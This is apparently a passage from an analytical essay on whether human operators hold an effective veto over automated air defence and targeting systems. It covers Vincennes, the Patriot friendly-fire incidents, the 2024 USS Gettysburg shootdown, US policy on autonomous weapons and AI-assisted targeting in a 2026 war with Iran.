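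These results are averages across groups, though, and can't establish why Petrov doubted the alarm. Two of his reasons, the small number of missiles and the unlikelihood of war, required no knowledge of software. His most technical reason, suspicion of an alarm that had passed every check, may have occurred to him only afterwards.

Petrov's view that war was unlikely was an expectation, like the belief on Vincennes that an F-14 was attacking, and it could have led him to explain away a real launch. But the coordinator on Vincennes reported something his display did not show, whereas Petrov reported what he thought the signal meant and never denied that the panel read LAUNCH.

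Whether technical training caused Petrov's doubt cannot be known, because no officer without it was in his position that night. His training probably made it easier to believe that the computer was wrong. But given how much he feared starting a war, he might have made the same decision with much less training.

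## Later attempts to give operators a real choice

After each incident, officials tried to give later crews what the earlier ones had lacked: clearer information after Vincennes, a reason to doubt the machine and someone else to ask after the Patriot shootdowns, and a second view of the missile fields after the false alarm at Petrov's station. The results were mixed. In December 2024, USS Gettysburg, an Aegis cruiser of the same class as Vincennes, shot down an American fighter, which allows an unusually direct comparison with 1988.

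### Clearer displays and the TADMUS experiments

On 19 August 1988 the Secretary of Defense approved the Department of Defense investigation of Vincennes and sent it to the Secretary of the Navy to act on its recommendations. These included Admiral Crowe's request for displays on which a captain could quickly find the crucial information. Showing altitude on the large screens would have been the most direct remedy for the false reports of a descent, because Captain Rogers would have seen it without asking anyone.

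The Navy also funded research into how crews decide under pressure, through an Office of Naval Research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). McCarthy, Johnston and Paris, who later built a trainer from its findings, trace the programme to the attack on USS Stark and the Vincennes shootdown. One branch worked on team training, and another on a display for the officers who decide whether to fire.

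*Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes the display. The prototype had six modules, each meant to help with a particular part of the job, and it combined data that officers otherwise had to put together. The designers wanted to give officers an accurate picture with as little mental effort as possible. On Vincennes, by contrast, officers had to compare successive altitude readings themselves to find out whether an aircraft was climbing.

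Both the training and the display improved performance under stress. Most of the training experiments used teams of three or five people. The display experiments used pairs, a captain and a tactical action officer, and the programme was meant to finish by combining the two remedies in a larger air defence team. In one experiment the training significantly changed how well teams performed, but the level of stress had no conclusive effect. This result does little to support Rear Admiral Fogarty's view that stress distorted what the Vincennes crew saw, but it does not refute it, because stress in an experiment is a weak substitute for the stress of a gun battle.

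TADMUS worked in tests, but a team can improve its overall performance either by acting sooner against real attackers or by making fewer mistakes about harmless aircraft, and only the second would have saved Flight 655. A better display also depends on the data behind it. It could have helped the crew of Vincennes, whose computers had the right altitude, but displaying a wrong classification more clearly would not have helped the Patriot crews.

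### A second view of the missile fields

The Soviet Union responded to the false alarm of 1983 by adding a satellite in geostationary orbit, where it stayed above the same point on the equator. It viewed the American missile fields from a different direction than Oko's other satellites did.

Sunlight set off the false alarm because the sun, some high clouds and one satellite happened to line up, and Petrov could check the warning only with a dim telescope on the same satellite. A second satellite far from the first is a good remedy because it would rarely be in line with the same clouds at the same moment. If one satellite reported a launch and the other detected nothing there, the duty officer would have evidence of an error within minutes, long before ground radar could help.

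The second satellite also used infrared sensors, so the two could share a weakness that a satellite and a radar would not. Outsiders cannot judge whether the second satellite prevented another false alarm, because almost no documents on Soviet nuclear accidents are public.

### Teaching Patriot crews to doubt

Hawley thinks the Army's most important change after 2003 was accepting that Patriot is not always right. Instructors added incidents like those in Iraq to the training. They also encouraged crews to query the system to check its classification of a track, and showed them how.

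This addressed a gap, but the Army mostly added the new material to old courses without making them much longer. Its personnel practices also moved people out of the control station before they became proficient. Hawley writes that the Army had received recommendations for new ways to train crews but had not adopted them.

By 2017, errors like those of 2003 were still occurring in operational tests of new Patriot software. They were most common when a test departed from its script and operators faced something they had not seen or trained for. Hawley gives no figures, so the rate may have fallen. But the pattern suggests that crews had learned to recognise the mistakes they had rehearsed, which is a narrower skill than judging an unfamiliar track. Hawley describes both crews who have only practised drills and software that can't handle ambiguity as "brittle".

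Hawley also warns against too much doubt. When many ballistic missiles arrive at once, a crew that supervises the computer too closely may be overwhelmed. In signal detection terms, a crew that simply becomes more suspicious has raised its criterion for firing, so it will hold fire against more real missiles as well as more friendly aircraft. He wants greater sensitivity, which means crews learning from hard cases when to trust the system and when to check it more closely. They would need much more time at the console to learn this.

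He took as his models what researchers call high-reliability organisations, such as air traffic control centres and nuclear submarines, whose staff stay wary even when nothing has gone wrong for a long time. He did not think Patriot units met that standard either before the war or in 2017.

### Giving the decision to the Air Force

After a Patriot battery shot down Lieutenant White's F/A-18, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, required them to get its specific authorisation for every engagement, even in self-defence. Until then, a battery could defend itself against an anti-radiation missile without asking, as the crew that shot down the Tornado believed it was doing.

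In principle, this gave Patriot crews the information they had most obviously lacked, from a source that didn't depend on Patriot's radar or software. An Air Force controller would be more likely to know which aircraft were returning to base. But Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask a controller and get an answer.

A crew had roughly 90 seconds to detect and engage a FROG-7 missile. If detection takes 20 seconds and preparing the launch takes another 20, 50 seconds remain for all human judgement. If the crew spends 10 of those checking the track, it has 40 left to reach the controller, explain the situation, and get an answer. Even a small delay on the line would use up most of that time, and getting no answer has the same effect as a refusal.

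Hawley concludes that the new rule essentially took Patriot out of the fight. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles and Patriot made no more launches, so the rule did no harm, which Hawley calls luck. Similar restrictions were still in force when he wrote in 2017.

The Air Force had a formal veto that was certain to take effect and a good chance of having better evidence, but it often had no time to use that evidence when the target was one Patriot was there to stop. The rule prevented mistaken shots mainly by reducing the number of shots overall.

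### Patriot's present controls

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Army's Patriot Air and Missile Defense System* (2026) states that the Army stopped using Patriot's automatic mode because of the friendly-fire incidents. The system still has that mode, but crews now use semi-automatic mode, in which a person in the control station must approve each engagement.

Hawley had argued for this change since 1992, at least as far as the switch is concerned. The change fits less well with his view that ballistic missile engagements are too fast and complex for semi-automatic mode. Perhaps that mode now helps crews more than it once did, or perhaps the Army accepts a higher risk of missing some missiles. The Congressional Research Service describes only the decision in the control station and does not discuss whether the Air Force must also approve.

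Approval mode brings the person back into every engagement but gives that person no new evidence. Upgrades to identification matter more for providing that evidence. According to the U.S. Army's *Patriot force halfway thru major modernization*, Patriot was gaining Mode 5, the encrypted successor to the Mode 4 that had performed badly in Iraq. Mode 5 also supplies the aircraft's position, which helps distinguish aircraft flying close together.

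The same upgrade lets operators request more information about a target through non-cooperative target recognition, which identifies an aircraft without any reply from it. This could have helped the crew that fired on the Tornado, because it does not rely on the aircraft's transponder, which was not working. An Army warrant officer said it would help prevent fratricide. That is plausible, but it was a prediction about new equipment, and the crew still has to think to make the request in time.

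### The shootdown by USS Gettysburg

On the night of 21 December 2024, the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman was in the Red Sea, hours after launching its first strikes on the Houthis, the movement that controls much of Yemen. The cruiser Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the carrier's strike group. The Houthis responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than Gettysburg's crew had expected.

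At about 11:25 p.m. GMT, early on 22 December local time, Gettysburg fired at an F/A-18F Super Hornet that was preparing to land on the carrier. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the jet for a cruise missile. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the two airmen first assumed that the ship was shooting at a Houthi weapon. Then the missile turned toward them, and they ejected before it hit.

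About a minute later, a second missile headed toward another Super Hornet. Its pilot lit the afterburners and delayed ejecting for one more second, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the jet. Nobody died. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) reports that the cruiser was also tracking another American jet but did not fire at it.

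The Navy published a heavily redacted investigation on 4 December 2025. The Navy's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), lists as causes too little joint training, a lack of cohesion in the strike group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup is the Navy's term for speaking up persistently when a colleague or superior is making a mistake. The summary omits the equipment faults, which take up much of the investigation.

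### Faults the watch team did not know about

Gettysburg had several ways to recognise a friendly aircraft, and most were working badly. Crew members told investigators that the IFF system often failed, sometimes leaving old replies on the display and sometimes not showing Mode 5 replies at all. Link 16, the data link on which friendly aircraft report their own position and identity, had been unreliable for weeks. Air Force Times reports that it was down that evening for about three hours, until shortly after 9 p.m. GMT.

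Gettysburg was also operating with reduced radar coverage until shortly before the shots, because its helicopter was landing. The radar on an E-2D Hawkeye, which watched the sky for the whole group, had problems too. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) lists these faults but also states that no mechanical failures contributed to the shootdown. The second statement can't be right as it stands, because the investigators counted the poor condition of the IFF system and the data link among the circumstances that made the decision to fire a bad one.

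The watch in the combat information centre changed while the aircraft were returning. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators did not know that the IFF system was malfunctioning. The jets appeared on their screens as unknown contacts. An operator who thought IFF was working would have taken a missing reply as a sign of an enemy. Investigators described the crew's state of mind as "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working properly.

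The crew also thought that all the friendly aircraft had already landed, so to them an unidentified object flying toward the carrier was almost certainly a threat. This belief came partly from poor planning. Gettysburg had not taken part in planning the strikes, and many of its watch team did not understand when the aircraft would leave or how they would return. After the Houthi response, commanders reassigned some of the returning strike aircraft to defend the group. The cruiser's captain told investigators that this surprised him and that he called his superiors to voice concern.

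The ships' crews had little chance to learn each other's habits. Gettysburg operated with the strike group on seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. Before the deployment, a shortage of refuelling ships cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days.

### The evidence that was available

Investigators found that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. They cited "multiple data points" that should have shown the aircraft were friendly, but much of the published report is blacked out.

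Kevin Eyer, a retired Navy captain who had commanded three Aegis cruisers, gave some likely examples months earlier in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. He relied on people he did not name, and his account runs as follows:

1. At least one operator on Gettysburg received a valid Mode 5 reply from the jet.
2. The ship then shut down part of its radar for the helicopter. When the radar found the jet again, somebody labelled it an incoming missile.
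3. Another operator recognised the jet by its radar emissions and reported this by pressing a button. The report got stuck in the computer system, and he did not repeat it aloud.
4. Somebody on the carrier said over the air defence radio circuit that the jet was friendly, but did not say it often or forcefully enough to be heard.

Eyer also describes a safeguard in the weapon system itself. Before any missile launch, the ship automatically challenges the target in Mode 5, and a valid reply blocks the launch, in effect vetoing the crew's decision to fire. But this veto depended on the same replies that were failing to get through the ship's software, so it was weakest on the night the crew most needed it. Eyer blames the delays in Mode 5 replies, electronic warfare reports and Link 16 position messages on software faults that nobody had disclosed to the ship.

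Another system, the Cooperative Engagement Capability, combines radar data from several ships and aircraft. Eyer writes that it could have identified the jet independently, but it was not working either, and the ship had not reported the fault.

Some of this remains unconfirmed, but the published findings match what Eyer says about the IFF trouble, the data link and the lack of forceful backup. He goes too far in calling the shootdown inevitable, since his own account includes several people who could have stopped it by repeating what they had said.

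The finding about sufficient information also needs care, because investigators can examine all the evidence together, while the captain had only what his team gave him. The investigators wrote that he "had low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. Information scattered among several people across a strike group does not give any one of them an effective veto. The finding is most persuasive about the weeks before the shootdown, when nobody was under constant fire and telling each new watch that IFF was unreliable required no new technology.

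### The admiral's veto

The strike group's commander could overrule Gettysburg, under the same system of command by negation used on Vincennes. A battle watch captain on his staff could also order a ship to stop firing. Air Force Times reports that the first warning came at 11:25, when the group's legal officer noticed a friendly symbol on a track that others had taken for a missile. Someone then called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us."

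The battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes, by which time both missiles had long since hit or missed. Investigators concluded that the admiral should have stopped the second shot. To do so, he would have had to understand the first one and act within about a minute. The War Zone also reports that some calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored. The officers who held the group's second formal veto had better access to evidence than the cruiser did, but they were no quicker to recognise the mistake.

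### Vincennes and Gettysburg compared

| | Vincennes, 1988 | Gettysburg, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | Airliner taken for an F-14 | Navy fighters taken for cruise missiles |
| The crew's expectation | An Iranian air attack | More Houthi missiles, and no friendly aircraft still in the air |
| Ship's data | Correct speed, altitude and IFF replies | Reduced radar coverage, with faulty IFF and data links |
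| Misleading IFF evidence | A Mode 2 reply from somewhere else | Genuine replies that did not appear |
| Contrary evidence | One officer's suggestion of an airliner, and the picture on USS Sides | Several signs that the jets were friendly |
| Superior with a formal veto | Agreed to the shot, with no independent picture | Did not stop the second shot |
| Crew's time in the area | About five weeks | Three days |
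| Deaths | About 290 | None |

Gettysburg had much better equipment than Vincennes. The War Zone's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser*, written soon after the loss, found the shootdown all the more puzzling given the more advanced sensors and decades of improvements to Aegis. Later findings help explain it. More networks gave the crew more ways to identify an aircraft, but also more equipment whose failure somebody had to notice and report. The crew did not know what had failed, so they interpreted missing data as information about the target.

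The largest difference from 1988 is that the display on Gettysburg was itself incomplete, whereas any crew member on Vincennes who watched the altitude on the display would have seen the correct figures. In 2024, a plain warning that IFF was not working would have helped much more than the clearer presentation that Crowe wanted.

The people behaved more alike in the two incidents. The officer on Vincennes who suggested the aircraft was an airliner apparently did so only once, and Commander Carlson on Sides kept his doubts off the radio. If Eyer's sources are right, people who recognised the mistake in 2024 also reported it once, or by pressing a button, and assumed the message had arrived. TADMUS had studied exactly this kind of team, and the Navy had been training crews in forceful backup, so the problem was already known.

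Both crews were also new to the fighting. Time reported in 1988 that Vincennes had been in the Gulf only since late May and first saw combat on the morning of the shootdown. On both occasions, the first public account was wrong or incomplete. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* listed errors in Crowe's first statement about Flight 655's speed, altitude, route and transponder. In 2024 Central Command at first mentioned only the jet that Gettysburg had hit, not the one it had missed.

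### Repairs since 2024

The Navy told reporters in December 2025 that it had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown correcting deficiencies in Aegis. It had also begun 15 training initiatives. A Navy official said the IFF problem existed "across the board", not only on Gettysburg, and that work on the software was continuing. The fleet had sent more than 30 surface ships into combat in the region.

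These figures measure effort, and results will take longer to judge. Repairing the software should make a true reply more likely to reach the operator. It helps less when the operator does not know that a repaired system has broken again, so the habit of reporting faults matters as much as the money. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) notes that investigators criticised people throughout the chain of command for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, wrote that a better assessment of the group's accumulated risks would have encouraged "a questioning attitude". Hawley had asked the Army for much the same attitude.

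### The aircraft lost over Kuwait in 2026

Three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait in March 2026, early in the war with Iran. Later reporting pointed to a Kuwaiti fighter pilot, although early statements had blamed automated air defences, so the incident may not belong in the record of those systems. CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (2026) describes the loss as Kuwaiti friendly fire, but cites sources rather than an official finding of cause.

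If a ground battery misclassified the three returning jets, that would suggest the problems of 2003 had persisted under another country's operators. If a pilot fired on them, the incident would raise questions about identification and coordination between allies, but would reveal little about whether a crew can overrule an automated system. Until an official finding establishes the cause, the incident cannot count as evidence for either conclusion.

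The same caution applies to an American F-16 lost over the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) reports Central Command's preliminary assessment that another US aircraft had targeted the F-16 by mistake. It was not yet clear whether anything had hit the F-16 before the pilot ejected.

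## Rules that require human judgement, and who is blamed when it fails

American rules already required human control of the weapons on Vincennes, at the Patriot batteries and on Gettysburg, and none of the shootdowns happened because somebody ignored that requirement. Critics of the requirement therefore doubt that it achieves much. Whether they are right depends partly on which version of it they mean.

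### Three standards

"Positive human control" is the traditional phrase in US air defence. Hawley connects it with a late-1980s law on missile defences, which prohibited systems that could open fire "except by affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". The law's text concerns long-range missiles early in their flight, but Hawley treats it as covering systems such as Patriot.

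Read literally, the law requires approval mode, because failing to object is not an affirmative decision. It also requires that the person have the right authority, but it doesn't specify what they must know or how long they must have to think. Near Karbala in 2003, the tactical director had authority and gave an order that released the missiles. That comes close to satisfying the wording of the law, although he had not decided to fire at anything.

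The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, has called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" since 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires considerably more than an operator at a console. Displays must make clear which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take by itself, and must give clear feedback on the system's status. A weapon that cannot finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must break it off or get further input from the operator.

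A display that met these requirements might have saved Lieutenant White, because the tactical director could have seen that bringing the launchers to ready would let the software fire without further human action. But none of them requires that the operator have a source of information outside the weapon, or a minimum time to use it.

The word "appropriate" can also be interpreted in many ways. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping the phrase from 2012 without clarifying it. Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the nine-country survey on automation bias, worked on the reissue as a Pentagon official. He told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive prohibits no particular weapon but sets requirements for all of them.

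The directive normally requires senior officials to approve new autonomous weapons before development and again before they enter service. It exempts supervised systems that defend bases or crewed ships against very fast or very large attacks, a description that closely fits Patriot and Aegis. Exempt systems must still meet the directive's other requirements.

"Meaningful human control" began as a campaigners' phrase in United Nations debates. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined it more precisely in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), with two conditions called tracking and tracing.

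Tracking means that the whole system of people and machines responds to the moral reasons of those who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the reason for firing is that a missile threatens the battery, but the object is a bomber on its way home, the system should hold its fire. Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

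Tracking resembles the test for an effective veto, since both depend on whether different facts would have changed the outcome. The Patriot's shootdown of the Tornado fails both. But a weapon could meet Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions without anyone holding a veto, if its designers had made it reliably spare friendly aircraft and one of those designers met the tracing condition.

| Condition of an effective veto | Positive human control | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Meaningful human control |
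|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evidence | Left open | Clear displays and data sources that staff can audit, but no outside source | The outcome must respond to the relevant facts, however the system learns them |
| Time | Left open | The engagement must fit the commander's intended time frame, with no minimum for the operator | Left open |
| Willingness to doubt | Left open | Training and realistic testing | Somebody must understand the system's capabilities |
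| Authority | Required | Required at "appropriate levels" | Somebody must be responsible, but need not be able to stop a shot |
| A refusal that takes effect | Implied, because the weapon may not fire without a decision | Operators must have clear procedures for switching functions off | Left open |

The American wording is under revision. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before, according to *Defining Autonomy* from CSIS, a Washington research centre. One stated aim was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. Gallego, a Democrat, warned against any revision that shortened testing or reduced operators' ability to use judgement.

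In late July, Tan (2026) still described the update as forthcoming in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, and complained that nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The deadline was 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it.

### How a rule can be met without control

Hawley's remark about a "warm body" at the control station is a short version of an argument that critics make against all such rules. In full it runs:

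1. An armed force satisfies the rule when an authorised person approves the engagement.
2. Approval does not make a mistaken engagement less likely if the person lacks the evidence, time or authority to refuse it for good reason.
3. Some of the people who approve engagements do lack these things.
4. An armed force can therefore satisfy the rule without having the control that the rule was meant to secure.

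Uninformed approval can change the outcome, though people sometimes overstate the second premise by denying this. The tactical director's order led directly to White's death, and an officer who refused at random would change many outcomes. But neither that order nor random refusal makes the outcome depend on whether the target is hostile.

The third premise is true of the crew that shot down the Tornado. The first is more doubtful. It matches how commanders and developers treated positive human control in Hawley's experience, but the 2023 directive requires more than a person's approval. A service that fielded a badly confusing display would violate the directive even if a person approved every shot. The critics' argument applies even less to the tracking condition, because approval alone cannot satisfy it.

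The argument is therefore a strong objection to positive human control, and to a Pentagon that enforces its own directive loosely. But it shows only that a crew can comply with the rules without being in control. How often that happens depends on the particular crew and its equipment.

### What defenders of approval can say

One reply is that approval leaves a person legally answerable. A Pentagon official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said in June 2026 that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool rests with "the human operator and the chain of command". The directive likewise requires everyone who authorises, directs or operates these weapons to act with appropriate care and within the law of war. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, describes three differently worded policies among Australia's partners that rest on the same body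 of law. On that view, a policy's wording has little effect on a commander's responsibility.

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes accepting that responsibility himself. He led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in August 2009. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. He immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

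He was responsible, but that had not given him any better evidence. Legal responsibility can improve later decisions, but it does much less good if it falls only on the person who fired than if it also falls on people who can change the conditions, such as those who set Patriot's criteria or decided which IFF codes a battery should load.

Ramos instead concludes that people must keep the lethal decision in close ground combat, with AI pointing out contradictions in the information they receive. He is less worried about autonomous weapons in the air, because he thinks the sky is uncluttered and targets there are easy to tell apart. The Tornado and Flight 655 are strong evidence against that. The Tornado was making a routine return and Flight 655 was flying a routine route, but the people who fired mistook both for attackers.

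A second defence of human approval is that it slows down strikes. Gallego told NOTUS that taking people out of the decision makes it easier to kill, and so easier to go to war. Slow approval does limit harm, even when the person approving knows nothing about the targets. Suppose software proposes 100 targets a day, ten of them wrong, and the staff have time to approve only 40, taken in no particular order. On average they will approve four wrong targets instead of ten. They will also approve 36 right ones instead of 90, so one strike in ten is still a mistake. A cap of 40 strikes a day would have the same effect.

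Delay is more useful if new information arrives in the meantime. Even a pause for no good reason might have given the Patriot system time to reclassify the Tornado, although if the target had been a real missile, the pause could have gotten the Patriot crew killed.

The most practical objection is that fast missile defence could not work if a person had to judge every shot. Hawley accepts this for large attacks, and the directive's exemption for defensive systems reflects the same concern. The objection is correct, but it supports the critics' main point that requiring a person to approve each shot does not supply judgement when nobody has time to judge.

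People can still exercise judgement earlier, when they decide what counts as a missile, where the weapon may fire and when to switch it to automatic. The officials who set Patriot's criteria had months to do this before the invasion of Iraq. A rule that required proof of this earlier work would be harder to satisfy by merely putting someone at the controls, and it would fit Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's standard better than a rule that requires human approval.

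### The moral crumple zone

A person who has a formal veto but little control may also be blamed when the system fails. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Elish, compares this role to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and of those responsible for it. Elish's examples include the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. After both, public attention centred on the operators' mistakes.

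Elish claims that people misplace the blame. To test this, we need to know how much control a person had, as well as whether they got into trouble. The evidence from the three incidents is mixed.

The Navy punished nobody for shooting down Flight 655. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci decided against a letter of censure for the captain's air adviser. Captain Rogers later received the Legion of Merit, a senior decoration, for his time in command, and the air adviser received a commendation medal. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families in a settlement with Iran, without admitting legal liability.

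The Vincennes case counts against Elish's thesis. The crew had much more control than the Patriot crews did, since one look at the aircraft's altitude would have exposed the mistake, yet they were officially excused. The case is also a problem for the argument that human approval is valuable because it makes someone legally responsible. The captain personally authorised the shot, about 290 people died, and he faced no legal consequences.

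The Vincennes case fits the idea of a moral crumple zone in one respect. The official explanation, that people had misreported good data, left the reputation of Aegis largely intact, although its displays had made the mistake easier. But that explanation was mostly accurate, and a moral crumple zone requires an inaccurate one. Admiral Crowe also asked for better displays, so the equipment did receive some criticism.

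The tactical director near Karbala is a better example. An Army board of inquiry recommended that he receive a reprimand from a general for failing to terminate the engagement after the missiles had launched. The board thought he had enough evidence to do so. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and considers the reprimand unwarranted, because the crews in both shootdowns had done what the Army trained them to do and their commanders encouraged.

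Hawley is right about the abort, which would have had to come within seconds. The director had more control over the order, and a reprimand for not knowing what mode his batteries were in would have been easier to defend. The board also condemned the Army's "rote drills", so it did not put all the blame on him.

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had even less information, and Central Command cleared them of negligence. If blame regularly fell on the people with the least control, we would expect this crew to have been blamed first.

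Stanislav Petrov correctly dismissed a false alarm, yet a few days later he received a reprimand for mistakes in the logbook. He told the BBC that he then kept silent for ten years because he thought the system's failure was shameful for the Soviet army. After the story came out, he received several international awards. The reprimand may have been meant to draw attention from the satellites to the paperwork, which would fit Elish's thesis, but there is no good evidence of the motive. A strict superior might have objected to the logbook anyway.

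These three incidents suggest that an operator's lack of control predicts blame less well than Elish's metaphor implies, and that blame also depends on whether the institution has reasons to defend its own people. Three incidents are too few to refute a claim about a tendency. In 1988 the United States was answering accusations from Iran, and punishing Rogers would have looked like agreeing with them. The Navy had less reason to protect the crew of Gettysburg in 2024, when the aircraft lost was its own. Its public summary listed failures of training and teamwork but omitted the faulty equipment.

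### AI-assisted targeting in the Iran war

In 2026 the dispute about human control moved from air defence to the choice of targets on the ground. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to require AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its language model, Claude, in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the Pentagon's response in February and March as unprecedented coercion of an American technology company.

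By then the United States was using such models in its war with Iran, where they helped troops analyse data and identify likely targets. According to NOTUS, Claude reportedly helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours.

That is one attack every 86 seconds, but the pace alone does not show that approval was empty, because many people can check targets at once. Seven officers working in continuous shifts could spend about ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets. To judge whether approval was empty, we would also need to know how many people reviewed the targets and whether they had anything to compare the software's output with.

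In the first days of the war, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school in Minab that they had labelled a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. The strike brought the military's use of AI under scrutiny, but AI's role in it has not been established. The reported facts are equally consistent with software proposing the target and with people taking it from an old list.

If outdated data was the cause, an officer who checked the school against the same records would have found the same wrong label, much as the Patriot batteries near Karbala confirmed one another's false missile detection. A recent photograph or a local source might have exposed the mistake, but another officer's approval alone would not have.

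Hurried approval is also harder to excuse for strikes on buildings. Automatic missile defence is justified because a Patriot crew may die if it waits. That argument does not apply to most fixed targets, because an armed force can give its officers more time to decide. Some ground targets do require a quick decision, such as those that move or a launcher about to fire.

Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The Tornado shootdown supports their general point, but it is not evidence that officers in the Iran war lacked the means to check what they approved.

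Directive 3000.09 may not cover this kind of software. It applies only to weapons, and a program is arguably not a weapon if it recommends a target to an officer, who then orders a strike with an ordinary missile. CSIS proposes treating the whole sequence from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system. A provision in the House of Representatives' defence bill would instead require guidelines for AI that supports, recommends or "materially" influences decisions about the use of force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

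The Senate Armed Services Committee's version, approved in June, is more detailed. Liang describes it as requiring that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene, shut it down and take manual control. The system would have to give them adequate monitoring data and keep records of how it selected targets. The bill would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. These provisions strengthen the operator's authority and the power to make a refusal effective. They do less to improve the operator's evidence, because the monitoring data comes from the system the operator is supposed to judge. The requirements Liang lists also include no minimum time for a decision. Over the summer it was uncertain whether Congress would pass the provisions.

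The committee also wants a central store of records on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could be the most useful part, because records of near misses would begin to supply the kind of data missing from the Patriot figures for 2003, which did not include alarms on which crews held their fire. But the bill relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to make sure that the weapons work in realistic conditions, and the Pentagon had proposed cutting that office's budget by two thirds.
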